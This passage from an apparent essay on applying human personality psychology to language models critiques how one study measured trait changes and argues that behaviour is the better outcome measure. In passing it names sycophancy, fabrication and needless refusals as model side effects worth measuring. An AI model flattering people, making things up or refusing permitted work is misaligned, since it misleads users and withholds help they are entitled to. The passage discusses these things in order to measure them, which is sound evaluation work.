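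Han and colleagues reported that telling models to play a self-regulated character reduced their agreeableness and openness, although both traits tended to be higher in instruction-tuned models with higher self-regulation. If the traits did fall, the correlation across models predicted the wrong direction of change. However, the reported figures don't establish that either trait fell, because they come from a regression that used all six trait scores at once to predict whether a model was playing the character. Conscientiousness rose sharply, so the negative coefficient for agreeableness could just mean that agreeableness rose less than usual for such a large rise in conscientiousness. Comparing average agreeableness scores with and without the character would show whether it fell.

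The same study shows why the outcome measure should be behaviour. When models played an agreeable character, they rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

### Uses of the analogy that survive

Developers can't test a model for every side effect, so human correlations can still help them decide what to measure. The link between warmth and giving way is a sensible place to start. But it would be a mistake to skip a trait because it is unrelated to the target trait in people. Fabrication and needless refusals are also worth measuring, even though no human study would suggest them.

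The analogy is stronger when a developer wants a model to play a described person. The model then has to fill in traits the description leaves out, and the obvious source is what it has learned about people. Even then, the result may resemble a stereotype more than a real person who fits the description, so anyone using models in place of survey respondents should compare the models' answers with those of real respondents.

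Psychologists' methods transfer to models better than their findings do. Reverse-keyed items, independent raters and tests of whether traits change in fixed proportions are useful because they work even if models don't have human personalities.
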